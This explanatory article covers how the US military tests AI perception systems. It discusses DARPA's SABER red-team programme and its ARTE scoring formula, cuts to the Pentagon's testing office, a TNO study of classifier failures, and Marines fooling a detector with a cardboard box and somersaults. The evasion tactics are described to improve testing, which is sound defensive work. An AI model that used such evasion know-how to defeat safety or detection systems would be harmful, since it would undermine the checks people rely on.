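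Live fire tests must include evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system or get round its intended function. Hiding under a cardboard box surely qualifies. But the manual doesn't specify who should devise the deceptions. Under the manual, testers should base the independent data on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for planning, which are unlikely to include tactics like somersaulting. A developer could meet the requirement for unfamiliar data with snow, fog and unfamiliar vehicles, without testing the detector against soldiers who are trying to evade it.

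Other guidance covers developmental testing, which finds and fixes faults while engineers are still building a system. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and completed a companion for autonomous systems that September (Department of Defense, 2025). Both have less force than the manual. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explained in a webinar on the new guidance that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it.

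The Department of Defense's developmental testing office concedes on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively. This is a good reason to let troops look for the gaps, since nobody can script a test for every case.

The manual also makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which received some of the GARD tools, responsible for issuing testing guidance and developing shared tools.

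### DARPA's red team

DARPA's current programme, SABER, is meant to build a model red team for AI on the battlefield. A red team tries to defeat its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* states that the security risks of such systems in operation "remain largely unknown" because researchers have mostly tried their attacks under controlled conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has a well-developed way to assess systems already in use.

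DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a 24-month plan for a government red team to carry out two exercises. Each will have four experiments, each lasting a week, spread over nine months. In the first exercise, the team will try to slow down a driverless ground vehicle on the way to its goal. In the second, it will try to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The first experiment in each exercise will use only existing methods to set a baseline, and later ones will add new tools.

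This setup is much closer to the Marines' game than most research on fooling AI. The red team gets no passwords and no copy of the model in advance, and its attacks have to work in real weather and from changing angles. The repeated experiments also allow retests, which a single day of free play lacks.

DARPA will score the red team with a measure called ARTE:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

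$P$ is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights, $\theta$, depend on the mission. DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the baseline by the third month of an exercise, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth.

The formula favors cardboard boxes. In an invented example where each weight is one third, a printed suit with $P = 0.2$, $T = 0.5$ and $C = 0.3$ scores 3, while a box with $P = 0.1$, $T = 0.02$ and $C$ close to 0 scores about 25. But ARTE doesn't reward variety, so a red team that used the same box in every experiment would score as well as one that found a new weakness each time, even though the second would be far more useful to the engineers.

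The choice of testers may matter as much as the formula. DARPA defines an AI red team as a team of experts, and it asked bidders for skills such as high-quality printing, light projection, hacking and electronic warfare. The eight Marines needed none of these skills to evade the robot. DARPA's definition of an attack includes physical changes to the environment, so the red team could also invite a few infantrymen, which would be worthwhile.

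No results appear to be public. Proposals were due in May 2025, so if work began that autumn, the exercise with ground vehicles would end around the autumn of 2026 and the one with drones in mid-2027.

### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation issued the 2024 manual and oversees tests of major weapons. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian lists it as one of SABER's partners. Its staff has shrunk considerably since then.

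In a memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the Pentagon's testing office that slowed the delivery of weapons. The memo left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, down from the 94 staff reported in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that the testing office's budget would fall by 80%.

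GAO, Congress's auditor, published the most detailed recent official account, *Weapon Systems Testing*, on 30 June 2026. The figures below are for authorised civilian posts, so they differ slightly from counts of actual staff.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

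Some posts have been restored, but few of them in land warfare, which would presumably cover a robot for an infantry squad. The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although the GAO attributes this to several factors. The GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

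None of this repeals the manual or stops the armed services from running their own tests, but it probably makes it less likely that someone outside a programme will ask awkward questions about it. Under the manual, the office reviews exceptions to the rules for systems on its oversight list, and that list is now a third shorter. A programme office that wants to deploy its robot has little incentive to invite eight Marines to try to evade it.

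### Can software find the failures?

Automated methods look more attractive when there are fewer testers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried one at TNO in the Netherlands. They used vision-language models to look for patterns in the mistakes of image classifiers, which name the object in a picture instead of searching a scene for it.

They first run the classifier on a set of test pictures and note which it gets wrong. A vision-language model then turns each picture, $x$, into a list of numbers, $e_x$, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. From each list they subtract the average for that class of object, $e_c$:

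$$r_x = e_x - e_c$$

Subtracting the average for beagles, for example, should leave mostly the surroundings, such as snow or a sofa. Software sorts the remainders into clusters, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, looks at ten pictures from each cluster and describes in five words what they have in common. If the classifier does badly on a cluster, engineers can use the description to see where it struggles.

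The researchers began with 887 pictures of dogs, because vision-language models were trained on many pictures of dogs. The classifier named the breed correctly in 90% of them. The method found nine sensible clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs on furniture, but left 53% of the pictures unclustered. The classifier's accuracy was 96% for dogs on grass and only 71% in a cluster that the model described as cluttered and blurred.

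That low figure may be partly luck, since the cluster held just 14 pictures and the classifier got about ten right. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would do that badly on 14 pictures about 4% of the time. Across nine clusters, a result that unusual would turn up at least once about a third of the time.

In a more convincing test, the researchers damaged the pictures with artificial snow, rain, blur or black bars. The classifier's accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted all the pictures into three clusters that largely followed the type of damage, even when the damage was slight. Most of the descriptions were reasonable.

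It worked much less well on military vehicles. The clusters it found in 289 images from three videos filmed in Ukraine mostly matched the source videos, which could already be identified from the file names. One cluster, on which the classifier scored only 44%, consisted almost entirely of poor footage from a single video, but its description didn't mention the poor quality. When Alblas and colleagues combined three military collections, most of the 22 clusters contained pictures from only one collection. They conclude that the method can't yet replace human checking, though it might later make that checking faster.

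They suggest that vision-language models have seen too few military vehicles, and that the vehicles' surroundings vary too little. Another weakness of their set-up is that, for the vehicles, the model they tested as a classifier also produced the lists of numbers, so the search might miss anything that model couldn't distinguish.

For the Marines' robot, this method's main limitation would be that it only sorts pictures somebody has already taken. Applied to pictures from the six days of walking, it might have shown that the detector performed poorly at dusk or with men carrying rifles. It couldn't have shown that the detector would miss somersaulting Marines, because those pictures didn't include any.

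Engineers can also use software to make new pictures, as Alcorn and colleagues did when they rendered fire trucks in odd positions. Rendering a person in 100 poses, at 20 distances and in ten kinds of light would produce 20,000 pictures. A detector running at 246 frames a second could process them in under a minute and a half, although rendering them would take longer. Eight Marines could hardly make 20,000 approaches in a year. Such a search would very likely have revealed that the robot had trouble with upside-down people.

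Automated testing would have found the box only if an engineer had thought to let the software cover people with objects. A chatbot might well suggest a cardboard box now, but perhaps because the Marines' story has been widely shared online since 2023. Troops can see what is lying by the road and combine poor ideas with good ones until something works, without anyone listing the possibilities for them.

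Troops have limits as testers. Marines from one squad have had the same training and may think alike. They also know that nobody will shoot them, so they are more willing to hide under a box than they would be in a war. And they rarely try the same trick 50 times with small changes, as an engineer would need to do to find out why it worked.

It makes sense to let troops test the detector before engineers simulate attempts to evade it. If two Marines reach the robot under a box, engineers can render that box at every distance, raise its rim a centimetre at a time and find the height at which the detector picks up their boots. The Marines can then test the result with real cardboard. If a programme could afford only free play or simulation, a day of free play would probably be better for an early prototype, because its engineers don't yet know which variables to search.
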